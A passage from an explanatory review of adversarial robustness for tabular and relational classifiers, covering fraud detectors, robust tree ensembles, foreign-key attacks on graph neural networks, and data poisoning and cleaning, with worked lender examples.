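| Table | Budget in dollars | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
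|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS payments | 10 | 79.0% | 74.9% | 40.1% | 72.6% |
| Bank account fraud | 1 | 75.5% | 70.9% | 48.3% | 70.4% |
| Simulated card purchases | 100 | 83.1% | 72.8% | 70.6% | 72.6% |

On the first two tables, robust accuracy rises by more than 20 points while clean accuracy falls by less than 5. On the third, the network loses 10 points of clean accuracy and gains only 2 points of robust accuracy. Most of that loss was avoidable, because another defence of the same network reached 82.1 percent clean and 71.5 percent robust accuracy.

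### One change that alters many columns

In these experiments, the attacker changes each column separately. Real fraud detectors also use columns calculated from many payments, such as the number of times a card was used in the last 24 hours. A thief can't set this number directly but can reset it by using a new card. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) simulates attacks on the original columns and then updates the calculated ones.

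Some calculated columns can be updated exactly when a thief changes a payment. If a card's payments in the last hour total 1,200 dollars and the thief lowers the latest one from 100 to 50, the new total is 1,150. A change in the time of a payment is harder because it alters which other payments fall within the last hour or day. For a busy merchant, Melo and colleagues look up the average value at the new time. For a single card, which has few payments, they use regression models to predict the new values. They removed the calculated columns that these models predicted poorly, which did not significantly reduce the detector's performance.

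They interviewed fraud experts to set the cost of each change in points.

| Change | Cost in points |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card with otherwise identical details | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

A budget of 30 points therefore rules out changing the card. Melo and colleagues used several rounds of adversarial training for their detector, an ensemble of decision trees. They altered only 5 percent of the frauds, because altering more gave similar final robustness and reduced performance on unaltered payments.

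The data included about 34 million online payments from a payment network, of which 1.2 percent were fraudulent. A detector that approved every payment would be 98.8 percent accurate, so Melo and colleagues instead measured the average share of frauds caught as the share of honest payments flagged rises from 0 to 1 percent. The ordinary detector scored 0.42. Moderate attacks lowered its performance by about 30 percent, and very aggressive ones reduced it to random guessing. Adversarial training prevented these drops but lowered performance by 4 to 7 percent when there was no attack.

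Whether that is worth it depends on how often thieves attack. Suppose moderate attacks occur in some weeks and not in others, and the trained detector performs equally well in both. If training lowers performance by 7 percent in weeks without attacks, it improves performance on average when attacks occur in more than 23 percent of weeks. If it lowers performance by 4 percent, the threshold falls to 13 percent of weeks.

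Six of the seven authors list an affiliation with Feedzai, which sells fraud detection, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The data are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. All the attacks were simulated, and the tests used the same kinds of changes as the training. Melo and colleagues suggest testing the method on data from before and after a real change in fraudsters' behaviour, which would provide much stronger evidence.

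### Robust decision trees

Ensembles of decision trees, like Feedzai's detector, are the usual models for tables. Each tree applies a series of tests to a row, such as whether a value is below 5, and the ensemble combines the trees' outputs. A random forest averages trees that it trains separately, while boosting adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The predictions of these ensembles change in jumps, so the gradient-based attacks used to train neural networks don't work on these models.

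Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, account for the attacker when choosing each split in a tree. They sort changes into four classes of cost, from negligible to high, and let the attacker move a value further when the change is cheaper. Within a column, the limit for raising a value can differ from the limit for lowering it.

Suppose six web links have the values 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 10 in a column. The first four are harmless and the last two are spam. An attacker can raise a value by 1 or lower it by 2. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 7.5, which separates the classes perfectly, but the attacker can push both 7 and 8 across it, so robust accuracy is four out of six, or 67 percent. A threshold of 5 misclassifies the harmless link at 7, but no other link can cross it, so clean and robust accuracy are both 83 percent. To find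 such thresholds, the algorithm assigns each link that could cross a candidate threshold to whichever side makes the split worse. It then chooses the threshold whose resulting split is best.

Chen and colleagues tested this on about 296,000 training links and 127,000 test links from Twitter. They measured robustness as the average cost of the cheapest change that fools a model. An exact solver finds that change, whereas a weak attack could miss it and make the trees look more robust than they are. The solver can take up to an hour for a single row.

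| Training | Accuracy | Harmless links flagged | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| Same limit for every column, small | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| Same limit for every column, large | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| Limits based on cost, smallest | 98.2% | 2.1% | 0.099 |
| Limits based on cost, second smallest | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| Limits based on cost, largest | 93.9% | 9.6% | 0.034 |

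Chen and colleagues highlight the model with the second smallest cost-based limits, which is 10.6 times as expensive to evade as the ordinarily trained model. The smallest limits look like a better choice, because they give nearly the same protection and 1.7 points more accuracy. They also give better accuracy and protection than the small uniform limit. The large uniform limit makes evasion most expensive, but its model flags one harmless link in eight. The model with the largest cost-based limits is both less accurate and less robust than the one with the smallest, so its lower accuracy does not reflect a tradeoff with robustness.

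Separate limits for each column can also overstate what an attacker can afford. Suppose a thief with 20 dollars can either switch to another type of card or change the device and email address, but can't do all three. A 20-dollar limit on each column would allow all three changes, so training may sacrifice accuracy to prevent an attack the thief can't afford.

### Making trees robust by changing their data

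The follow-up study by Kireev and colleagues uses a total budget and does not change the tree-building algorithm. A neural network first learns a list of numbers for each category, such as each email domain, while a simulated attacker switches between categories. The method then merges categories with similar lists and trains ordinary trees on the merged data. If two cheap email domains become one category, switching between them no longer affects the prediction. The budgets are the same as for TabNet.

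| Table | Model | Clean accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS payments | random forest | 83.6% → 81.0% | 48.0% → 81.0% |
| IEEE-CIS payments | boosted trees (LightGBM) | 81.2% → 79.3% | 53.9% → 78.5% |
| Bank account fraud | random forest | 72.3% → 65.8% | 42.8% → 65.8% |
| Bank account fraud | boosted trees (LightGBM) | 74.1% → 68.1% | 49.2% → 67.5% |
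| Simulated card purchases | random forest | 78.0% → 73.4% | 55.2% → 66.7% |
| Simulated card purchases | boosted trees (LightGBM) | 83.1% → 79.6% | 69.9% → 72.5% |

On IEEE-CIS, the forest gains 33 points of robust accuracy while losing less than 3 points of clean accuracy, and it beats the adversarially trained TabNet on both measures.

The method caused part of the 6-point loss for boosted trees on the bank account table. When a newer kind of network learned the lists of numbers, the same trees reached 71.4 percent on both clean and robust accuracy, which more than halved the loss. Merging too many categories also lowered accuracy. For an ensemble of very small trees on this table, merging less aggressively raised clean accuracy from 68.1 to 71.6 percent and robust accuracy from 67.7 to 70.9 percent.

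### Results from 2025 and 2026

If the attacker can make only very small changes, trees can become robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared several methods on up to 10,000 rows from each of six tables. On IEEE-CIS, the attacker could shift every column, but only by about 0.00015. These shifts reduced an ordinary random forest's accuracy from 77 percent to 10 percent. A forest trained with GROOT, a method that accounts for attacks when choosing each split, had 77 percent clean accuracy and 76 percent robust accuracy. Robust boosting reached 78 percent on both but took 47 minutes to train, compared with 2.5 seconds for GROOT.

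The ordinary forest was therefore weak on this table because of how it was trained, not because accuracy and robustness conflict there. But we can learn little from such tiny shifts about a thief who buys a different card. Gerlach and colleagues also suspect that some boosted trees on IEEE-CIS became more robust only because they predicted the larger class more often.

Adding altered rows to the training data can also leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) enlarged the training data by a quarter this way for XGBoost in a security application, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.001. However, the retrained model became slightly easier to fool with another attack, which estimates gradients by probing the model. Jumps in the original model's predictions had made those estimates useless, so part of that model's apparent robustness came from the attack's weakness.

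*FraudBench* tested how much an attack's success depends on which columns the attacker can change. On IEEE-CIS, freezing the columns a thief can't control suppressed attacks that produced valid rows. On a Lending Club table, an attack that respected the integrity constraints and changed only columns a borrower controls still produced about 2,800 successful altered rows on average. Adversarial training was the strongest of the defences compared, and capping unusually high or low values was unreliable.

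A few columns that are low-cost to change can make several types of model easy to evade. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) trained four types of model, including a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees, on 11,055 websites. They assigned a cost of 1 or 2 units to changes that take up to a day, such as installing a free security certificate, and 4 or 8 units to changes that take weeks, such as building up web traffic. All four models were at least 92 percent accurate without an attack, but the median cost of getting a detected phishing site past each one was only 2 units. More than 80 percent of the changes in the lowest-cost attacks involved three columns.

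Removing some of the cheap columns didn't always raise the cost of evasion. With eight columns, most of them expensive to change, the median cost was still 2, because the eight included the security certificate, which is cheap to change. Allagan and colleagues conclude that no classifier can raise the cost of evasion above a certain floor unless the columns or their prices change. But their proof assumes that a given share of detected sites can evade the classifier with one cheap change. A classifier that ignores every cheap column doesn't meet that assumption, so their result applies only to the models they trained and others with the same weakness.

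## Databases of linked tables attacked through their links

Some columns in a fraud detector's data summarise other rows, such as a card's payments in the last day. Such dependencies occur throughout a database of several tables, because its rows refer to each other by keys. Relational deep learning trains a neural network directly on these references, which an attacker can also change.

### Three tables as a graph

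A primary key identifies a row, and a foreign key is a column that holds the primary key of a row in another table. *Towards Foundation Models for Relational Databases* (2026) gives the usual way to translate a database into a graph. Each row becomes a node labeled with its table, and each foreign-key reference becomes an edge labeled with the pair of tables it joins.

Suppose a lender keeps these three tables.

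| Employer key | Employer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Bakery |
| 2 | Cleaning firm |

| Applicant key | Employer key |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1 |
| Ben | 1 |
| Carl | 2 |
| Dora | 2 |

| Past loan | Applicant key | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Ana | 0 |
| 12 | Ben | 2 |
| 13 | Carl | 7 |
| 14 | Dora | 1 |

A graph neural network computes a list of numbers for each node and revises it in rounds. Heijmans (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Multigraph Neural Networks*, writes a round as

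$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{UPDATE}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}\big\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \text{ linked to } v\big\}\Big).$$

Each node combines its neighbours' numbers, for example by averaging them, and uses the result to update its own. After three rounds, a node's numbers can depend on rows three links away.

A simple network for the lender could pass each loan's missed payments to the applicant, average them over each employer's staff, and add that average to each applicant's own number of missed payments. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 4. Suppose Carl's employer key then changes from 2 to 1.

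| Applicant | Score before | Decision before | Score after | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | approve | 3 | approve |
| Ben | 3 | approve | 5 | refuse |
| Carl | 11 | refuse | 10 | refuse |
| Dora | 5 | refuse | 2 | approve |

Carl gains nothing, but Dora gets a loan and Ben loses one, although nobody changed their records. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018) noted early on that links might make predictions more robust, because each prediction rests on several records, or less robust, because manipulating a single record might affect many others.

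Links also complicate the definition of reach. In a single table, an attacker alters a row by changing its own columns, but with linked tables, Dora's prediction also depends on Carl's record. Robust accuracy also assumes a separate budget for every row. If the attacker has one budget for the whole database, the worst changes for Ana and Ben may together exceed it, in which case robust accuracy calculated row by row is too low.

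### Changing references without breaking the rules

*Structural Adversarial Attacks on Relational Deep Learning under Integrity Constraints* (Gany, Cautis and Maniu, 2026) studies an attacker who knows how the graph is built and how the model is trained, but can act only on the database. The attacker can redirect a limited number of foreign keys. Every key must still point to an existing row, and each foreign-key entry must point to exactly one row. The changes must also preserve functional dependencies, which are rules that one column's value determines another's. If the lender's applicant table also stored the employer's town, for example, the town in Carl's row would have to match his new employer.

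Carl's change satisfies all of these rules, so a database that checks its keys would accept it. The rules do make the worst attack harder to find, because the edits are discrete and their effects don't simply add up. For example, two applicants who move to the same employer change the same average.

Gany and colleagues compared five attacks that use the model's gradients to choose edits with two that choose them at random. They used rel-f1, a database of Formula 1 results in RelBench, a public collection of prediction tasks on relational databases. *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (2026) lists 9 tables and 13 foreign-key columns in rel-f1. The gradient-based attacks consistently did more damage than the random ones when the model predicted a number, but their advantage was smaller when it predicted a class. Gany and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage to the fact that few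 labels flipped and to the greater local stability of classification outputs.

The same pattern appears in the lender's example, where Ana's score triples but the decision stays the same. The attack would show up in a measure of numerical error but not in accuracy. Stable labels are therefore weak evidence of a robust model, because many scores may have moved close to the threshold. Gany and colleagues' summary of their results includes no accuracy figures or defence, so it is unclear how much protection would reduce accuracy.

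Heijmans tests adversarial training as a defence on synthetic payment networks for detecting money laundering. Each payment refers to a sending and a receiving account, and the attacker can redirect up to 10 percent of payments to other recipients while keeping the number of short payment cycles about the same. The model looks for eleven patterns, such as money that returns to its origin through other accounts. Its score is the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over the patterns. This area is large when the model finds rare cases without many false alarms. The attack lowered the score from 99 to 80 percent, and adversarial training raised the score under attack to 88 percent.

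The true labels in this benchmark depend on the payments. If the attacker redirects a payment that completed a cycle, the account may no longer lie on any cycle, and a model that stops flagging it is right. But the attack's objective compares predictions with the original labels. If the reported scores do the same, part of the fall from 99 to 80 percent comes from counting correct answers as errors.

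### Labelling linked rows together

Earlier work used a different kind of model, called collective classification, which chooses the labels of all linked rows jointly. An associative Markov network, for example, gives every possible labelling $y$ of the rows a score such as

$$\sum_i s_i(y_i) \;+\; w \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{linked}} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y_j\}, \qquad w \ge 0,$$

and picks the labelling with the highest score. Here $s_i$ measures how well a label fits the row's own columns, and $w$ rewards linked rows for having the same label. If a web page's own words favour "spam" by 1 point, but it links to two clearly honest pages and $w$ is 0.8, the network calls it honest.

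In *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, Torkamani (2013) trained such networks against an attacker who can change a limited number of values in yes/no columns across the whole dataset, but no links. The correct labelling must score higher than every other labelling by a margin, even after the worst permitted changes. A linear programme finds those changes, and with two labels its solution is exact, so the best weights can be found in polynomial time.

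The tests used ten synthetic graphs of 100 nodes each, political blogs labelled liberal or conservative, and Reuters news articles on four topics. When the training settings were chosen for an attacker who could change 20 percent of the words or attributes present, the error on unaltered data rose by less than 1 percent on the synthetic graphs and on Reuters, and fell slightly on the blogs. Under a strong enough attack, the ordinary network did worse than a classifier that didn't use links, because mislabelled nodes made their neighbours more likely to be mislabelled too.

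Torkamani suggests that adversarial training helped on blogs because the topics people wrote about changed between the training and test pages. The model learned from pages collected in early May 2012 and was tested on pages from late May. Ordinary training gave a few words very high weights, while adversarial training spread the weight over many words, so the model depended less on any word that fell out of use.

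Spreading the weight across many entries is the opposite of what adversarial training did for the lender with 900 behavioural columns, where it removed the weak columns. The lender's attacker could shift every column at once. An attacker who can change only a limited number of entries does less harm when no single entry matters much, and spreading the weight need not reduce clean accuracy by much.

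In *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*, Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020) let the attacker add and delete links but not change the columns. They trained a robust version of the same kind of network against a simulated attacker who could change 10 percent of the links. They tested it on four datasets, each split evenly into training and test data.

| Dataset | Rows | Links | What a link means |
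|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters articles | 862 | 1,860 | similar text |
| University web pages | 877 | 2,282 | similar text |
| Cora papers | 852 | 838 | citation |
| CiteSeer papers | 1,192 | 953 | citation |

When a small share of the links was changed, the ordinary network became less accurate than a linear classifier that ignores links. The robust network lost accuracy much more slowly and remained more accurate than the linear classifier even under large attacks. On unaltered data, it was nearly as accurate as a graph convolutional network, a common type of graph neural network, except on Reuters, where it was more accurate.

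### Why the loss looked small

In both studies, the attacker could change the columns but not the links. Torkamani's synthetic nodes had eight neighbours on average, seven of them from the same class. If those neighbours' labels were known and each agreed independently with probability 7/8, a majority vote would be right about 99 percent of the time. The model has to infer the labels, so an attacker can still corrupt them by changing the neighbours' columns, but several neighbours must be misclassified to change the prediction for one node. The links worked much like the frozen columns that let a lender be both accurate and robust.

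Some of the links also repeated information already in the columns. Zhou and Vorobeychik created the links in two of their datasets by joining each document to the three with the most similar text. When an attacker cuts such a link, the documents still contain the words that produced it. A foreign key to an employer or a device usually carries information that appears nowhere else, so losing it may harm the classifier more.

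On unaltered data, misleading links hurt the graph convolutional network used for comparison. About 10 percent of the Reuters links, for example, join articles with different labels. When Zhou and Vorobeychik removed each misleading link with a probability of 50 or 80 percent, the convolutional network improved, markedly on the university pages. They acknowledge that their robust network gives up some accuracy when the links are of high quality. Cleaning a database could therefore reveal a trade-off that its errors had hidden. The comparison is also between two different kinds of model, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to robust training.

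### When the prediction ought to change

Adding a few links can change which label is most likely to be right. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) call a model over-robust if its prediction was correct before such a change and stays the same afterward. Measuring this requires knowing the most likely label for every altered graph, so they generated graphs from a known distribution and calculated the best possible classifier.

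Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two equally common classes. Two nodes are linked with a probability of 0.63 percent if they share a class and 0.15 percent if they don't. If the classes represent honest and fraudulent accounts, each link to an honest account multiplies the odds that a new account is honest by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2, and each link to a fraudulent one divides them by 4.2.

Suppose a new account has three honest neighbours and one fraudulent one, each neighbour shifts the odds towards its own class by a factor of 4.2, and the account's own columns favour honesty by a factor of 1.65. The odds that the account is honest are $4.2^2 \times 1.65$, or about 29 to 1. Adding two links to fraudsters lowers the odds to 1.65 to 1, and adding a third raises the probability of fraud to 72 percent. A classifier that still labels the account honest after the third link counts as robust by the usual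 measure, but its label is probably wrong.

The next table shows how often adding links to the other class changed a node's most likely label. A node's own columns are more informative when the class centres are farther apart, measured in standard deviations.

| Distance between centres | Best accuracy, columns only | Best accuracy, columns and links | Label changes after 1 link | After 2 links | After 4 links |
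|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11% | 31% | 73% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9% | 26% | 67% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

Gosch and colleagues then attacked several kinds of graph neural network, allowing as many changes to each node as it had links. At a distance of 0.5, 30.3 percent of a graph convolutional network's measured robustness was over-robustness. With a stronger attack, Nettack, the figure was 11.4 percent. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known labels of training nodes along the links, reduced the share from 30.3 to 20.9 percent. It did not lower accuracy on unaltered graphs, and it often made the networks more robust to genuine attacks.

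On real graphs the best classifier is unknown, so over-robustness is harder to establish. In Cora-ML, a citation network, the median prediction for a paper with one link stayed the same after more than 10 changes to its links. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness in the most stable predictions, but some of those papers may have very informative text.

They also prove that classifying one newly added node involves no trade-off, provided that the best possible classifier is among the models considered. Their robust error counts a prediction as wrong if it changes when the best classifier's answer does not, or the reverse. The best classifier therefore has no robust error, as the true rule had none in the tables of yes/no columns, and by definition it has the lowest ordinary error.

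That standard suits an honest account that criminals take over, because the account really has changed, but it doesn't suit a disguise. If a fraudster tries to look respectable by paying honest shops, the best classifier for ordinary data would accept the disguise, and that would be correct under the theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a trade-off for forged links.

### What ignoring the links costs

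A lender worried about forged links can use a model that ignores them. Like the masked models for payments, such a model is immune to attacks on links, so any defence should be compared with it. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026), in *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, made this comparison for several kinds of model. They attacked only the links of fraudulent nodes, with separate penalties for adding and deleting each type of link. In 58 of 90 combinations of data, model and attacker, an ordinarily trained model with links did worse under attack than its counterpart without them.

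The results below show how often boosted decision trees rank a random fraudulent node above a random honest one when links that reveal identity, such as a shared user, are easy to manipulate.

| Data | No links, with or without attack | Links, ordinary training: clean | Under attack | Links, adversarial training: clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 93.5% | 96.0% | 44.2% | 96.2% | 91.9% |
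| Amazon reviews | 97.7% | 98.6% | 97.1% | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| Company accounts | 78.9% | 78.5% | 47.3% | 78.4% | 74.8% |
| Simulated card payments | 84.5% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 86.4% | 70.2% |
| Crowd workers | 73.4% | 81.8% | 52.4% | 81.8% | 68.0% |

Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training lowers performance on unaltered data by at most half a point and improves every result under attack. By this comparison, the tradeoff appears small, as it did in the work on collective classification. But the model without links still performs better under attack on every dataset except Amazon. Compared with the adversarially trained model, dropping the links lowers clean performance by 2.7 points on Yelp and 8.4 points on the crowd-worker dataset. For models with links, the figures under attack come from the strongest attacks tried, so their true worst-case performance may be lower.

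Sparse links are dangerous in the company data, where between 70 and 91 percent of the fraudulent companies have no neighbours through a given type of link. If a network averages over neighbours, one new link among ten moves the average a tenth of the way towards the new neighbour's value, but a company's only link determines the average completely. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim therefore propose using a type of link only for nodes that have at least a minimum number of them. In a simplified model, they prove that this beats both dropping the links and reducing their weight for all nodes, as long as some nodes are isolated, the links are informative and the attacker can't add enough links to reach the minimum. On real data it helped for 2 of the 17 types of link tested, by up to 6 points.

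### How much of the frontier is known

For that simplified model, one can calculate the attack budget at which links stop being useful. Suppose a fraudulent account has 10 links, 6 of them to other fraudsters, while only 10 percent of an honest account's links lead to fraudsters. The fraudster can match the honest pattern by adding 50 links to typical honest accounts, since 6 of 60 is 10 percent, or by deleting an average of 5.6 links to accomplices. If adding a link uses 1 unit of the budget and deleting one uses 5, the first method takes 50 units and the second about 28. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim prove that once the attacker's budget covers the smaller amount for every type of link, no linear detector that uses links does better under attack than one without them. Below that budget, links can still help, but only a detector that gives less weight to the easily manipulated ones is guaranteed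 to benefit.

Their theory also implies that the best type of link for a platform to make harder to forge is usually the one where a unit of the attacker's money changes the score most. For a linear model, this rule identified the most effective type in 15 of 16 cases, while choosing the most informative type or the cheapest one was right in at most 7.

For real databases, the experiments give a few points that the frontier can't lie below, but no upper limit. The calculation with conflicting rows could give an upper limit if each attacker could change only their own links and no prediction depended on anyone else's. A fraudulent row would then conflict with an honest one if the fraudster could copy both its links and all the columns that differ. When one change affects several predictions, as Carl's did, the calculation has to compare whole databases. With 1,000 applicants and 50 employers,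 an attacker who can change two employer keys can produce about 1.2 billion different databases.

The separate budgets may matter less in practice than this suggests. When Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim attacked all fraudulent nodes together, the results differed from the node-by-node worst case by only 0.1 points on average and 5.1 at most. The prices matter more, and Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim assumed theirs. In a test with misjudged prices, relying on the estimate made the detector worse than one without links in 11 of 40 trials, usually because a link that was cheap to forge had been judged expensive.

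## Repairing and extending relational training data

Most of the defences so far changed how a classifier learns. A lender can instead change its training table by correcting, deleting or adding rows. In *Data Enhancement for Binary Classification of Relational Data*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2025) study such defences against two threats. One is poisoning, in which someone has corrupted features in the training data too subtly for people to notice, and the defender has to find and correct them. The other is evasion by methods that don't appear in the training data, which the defender prepares for by adding altered rows. Fan and colleagues conclude that correcting poisoned data can improve accuracy and robustness at the same time, but that preparing for unseen attacks involves an inherent tradeoff between them.

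### A poisoned loan table

The lender with four kinds of application faces both threats. A and C applicants are bad, while B and D applicants are good. A and C applicants can also submit form B, which B applicants submit honestly. Suppose the lender has 1,000 past loans (300 A, 200 B, 100 C and 400 D), and its algorithm gives each form its most common label. A dishonest broker then adds 500 fictitious repaid loans on form A. These outnumber the 300 real defaults, so the lender starts approving form A.

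The lender can delete the fictitious loans. It can also add two altered copies of every row, which makes it refuse form B.

| Training table | Forms refused | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | C | 70% | 60% |
| Poisoned, altered copies added | B and C | 50% | 50% |
| Cleaned | A and C | 100% | 60% |
| Cleaned, altered copies added | A, B and C | 80% | 80% |

The percentages refer to real future applicants. Deleting the fictitious loans raises clean accuracy by 30 points, with or without the altered copies. It raises robust accuracy by the same amount only with the copies. Otherwise, robust accuracy stays at 60 percent, because A applicants who can't get a loan with their own form switch to form B.

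Adding the altered copies to the poisoned table makes both accuracies worse. The lender then rejects honest B applicants, while A applicants don't need form B because their own form gets them a loan. If the table has been cleaned, adding the copies only restores the tradeoff this lender faced before the broker arrived. A lender that suspects poisoning should therefore clean its table before adding the copies.

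Removing poisoned rows can raise clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy. If a rival instead adds 250 fictitious defaults on form B, the algorithm refuses that form, and clean and robust accuracy are both 80 percent. The rival has accidentally moved the lender to the robust end of the frontier. Deleting these rows returns the lender to 100 percent clean and 60 percent robust accuracy.

### Why better data cannot pass the frontier

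However a lender changes its training table, the product of training is still a classifier. The frontier limits every classifier, so no change to the training data can take the lender past it. If $T$ is the change to a training table $D$, $L$ is the learning algorithm and $F(a)$ is the height of the frontier at clean accuracy $a$, then

$$f = L(T(D)) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{robust accuracy of } f \;\le\; F(\text{clean accuracy of } f).$$

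This also covers a defence that rewrites each row before prediction, because the rewriting step and the classifier together form one classifier of the original rows.

The frontier depends on who will apply for loans and what they can alter. A broker who poisons the training table changes neither, so the frontier stays where it was and the classifier drops below it. Removing the poison can therefore raise both clean and robust accuracy. A data-side defence can also recover accuracy lost to a shortage of rows or a poor training method. On the phishing table in TabularBench, for example, Simonetto found that ordinary training with synthetic rows from GOGGLE or CTGAN could outperform adversarial training on real rows alone. But once a classifier is on the frontier, new training rows can only move it along the frontier or below it.

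### Gaining robustness without losing accuracy

In their abstract (ACM, 2025), Fan and colleagues report that their method was at least 20.4 percent more robust and 2.02 times faster than the best existing methods on real-life datasets, without lowering the classifier's accuracy. This result is compatible with an inherent tradeoff if the original classifiers were below the accuracy–robustness frontier.

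With the loan table, cleaning alone would raise clean accuracy from 70 to 100 percent, and adding altered copies of rows would then lower it to 80 percent. Comparing only the original and final tables hides this loss, because clean accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent overall and robust accuracy rises from 60 to 80 percent. Measuring both accuracies after cleaning and again after adding the altered rows would reveal the tradeoff.

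The figure of 20.4 percent compares the method with other defences, so it doesn't measure how close any of them came to the frontier. The size of the improvement also depends on whether the figure is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If the best existing method had a robust accuracy of 50 percent, the new method would reach 60.2 percent under the first reading and 70.4 percent under the second.

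To measure accuracy after poisoning, the lender needs test rows from a source that the poisoner couldn't reach, such as loans that its own staff have checked against bank records. Suppose the lender instead tests its classifiers on held-out rows from the poisoned source, with the same share of fictitious loans. The classifier trained on the poisoned table gets 80 percent of these rows right, because its predictions for form A match the broker's fictitious loans, while the classifier trained on the cleaned table gets 67 percent right. Cleaning seems to have lowered accuracy by 13 points, although accuracy on real applicants rose from 70 to 100 percent.

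A lender can also use a table it trusts to test its cleaning method. It poisons a copy of the table, cleans the copy, and compares a classifier trained on the cleaned copy with one trained on the original. If poisoning lowers accuracy from 90 to 70 percent and cleaning raises it to 85, the cleaning has recovered three quarters of the loss. The test shows only how well the method handles the kinds of poisoning the lender thought of.

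### Preparing for attacks that have not happened

Suppose the lender has caught C applicants who named a false purpose to obtain form B, but has never seen an A applicant overstate an income. Approving form B gives 100 percent clean accuracy and 90 percent robust accuracy against the known attack, both higher than if the lender refused it. If A applicants start overstating their incomes too, robust accuracy drops to 60 percent.

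The lender can prepare for the new attack by adding training rows that show A applicants on form B, labelled as defaults. If it adds enough of them, it refuses form B, and clean and robust accuracy are both 80 percent whether or not the attack comes. This lowers clean accuracy by 20 points. If the attack never comes, robust accuracy is also 10 points lower than it would have been. If only expected robust accuracy matters, the lender should refuse form B when it thinks the chance of the new attack is above one third.

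The loss arises because the added rows contradict those of honest B applicants. If an A applicant's lie instead produced a form that no honest person submits, the lender could label that form bad without misclassifying any honest applicant. The inherent tradeoff that Fan and colleagues describe therefore can't mean that there is a loss on every table. If a table has no conflicts, a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists, and adding well-chosen rows might help a learner find it.

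Whether an attack counts as unseen also depends on the range of attacks the defender simulates. Melo and colleagues found that their fraud detector generalised well to new attacks in testing, but those attacks made the same kinds of changes as the ones used in training. That protection does not extend to a thief who alters a column the simulation held fixed.

### Choosing which rows to change

Fan and colleagues show that both problems are intractable, so finding the best solution for a large table may take too long. Simplified versions of the problems show where the difficulty comes from.

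A lender choosing altered rows to add to its training data has room for two more, and each candidate would train the classifier to resist some of six attacks.

| Candidate row | Attacks it protects against |
|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Q | 1, 2, 5 |
| R | 3, 4, 6 |

The obvious method is to take the row that covers the most attacks, then the row that covers the most of those remaining. That selects P and one of the others, which covers five attacks, while Q and R together cover all six. Choosing a fixed number of rows to cover as many attacks as possible is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. The obvious method always covers at least 63 percent as many attacks as the best choice, which would often be good enough. In practice the choice is harder, because adding one row can change how much another helps.

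Training data may contain pairs of rows that contradict each other, such as two loans with the same interest rate and term where the larger loan has the smaller instalment. At least one row in each such pair must be wrong. Cleaning the data by deleting the fewest rows that remove every contradiction means finding a smallest vertex cover. When every conflict joined two differently labelled rows, pairing good rows with bad ones solved this problem quickly. That method doesn't work here because any two rows may contradict each other.

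A simple alternative is to take any contradictory pair, delete both rows, and repeat until no contradiction remains. Since at least one row of each pair must be deleted, this method deletes at most twice as many rows as necessary. If one corrupted loan row contradicts 50 correct ones, the method deletes the corrupted row and one correct row.

Fan and colleagues integrate the repair of the table with the training of the classifier, instead of repairing the table once beforehand. This is useful because the most useful altered rows depend on the current classifier. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a stated income above 3,000, and applicants can overstate their incomes by 500. Bad applicants who earn between 2,500 and 3,000 can then cheat. If the lender adds their altered rows and the threshold moves to 3,300, those who earn less than 2,800 can no longer reach it. The next round should concentrate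 on bad applicants who earn between 2,800 and 3,300. Rows chosen for the original classifier would miss those who earn more than 3,000.

### How much damage a few rows can do

The broker had to add more than 300 rows to change the majority label on form A, because the algorithm treats each form separately. Someone who could change the labels of existing rows would need to change only 151. Many algorithms use the whole table for every prediction, and a much smaller share of poisoned rows can be enough to change their output.

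A hypothetical lender has records of 500 repaid and 500 unpaid loans. The average monthly income is 4,000 for borrowers who repaid and 2,000 for those who didn't, and incomes in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 800. The lender's classifier assigns each applicant to the group whose average income is closer to the applicant's. A poisoner then adds 50 fictitious defaults, just under 5 percent of the enlarged table, each with a stated income of 100,000.

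| Training data | Average income, unpaid loans | Who gets a loan | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 2,000 | incomes above 3,000 | 89% |
| With 50 fictitious defaults | 10,909 | incomes below 7,455 | 50% |
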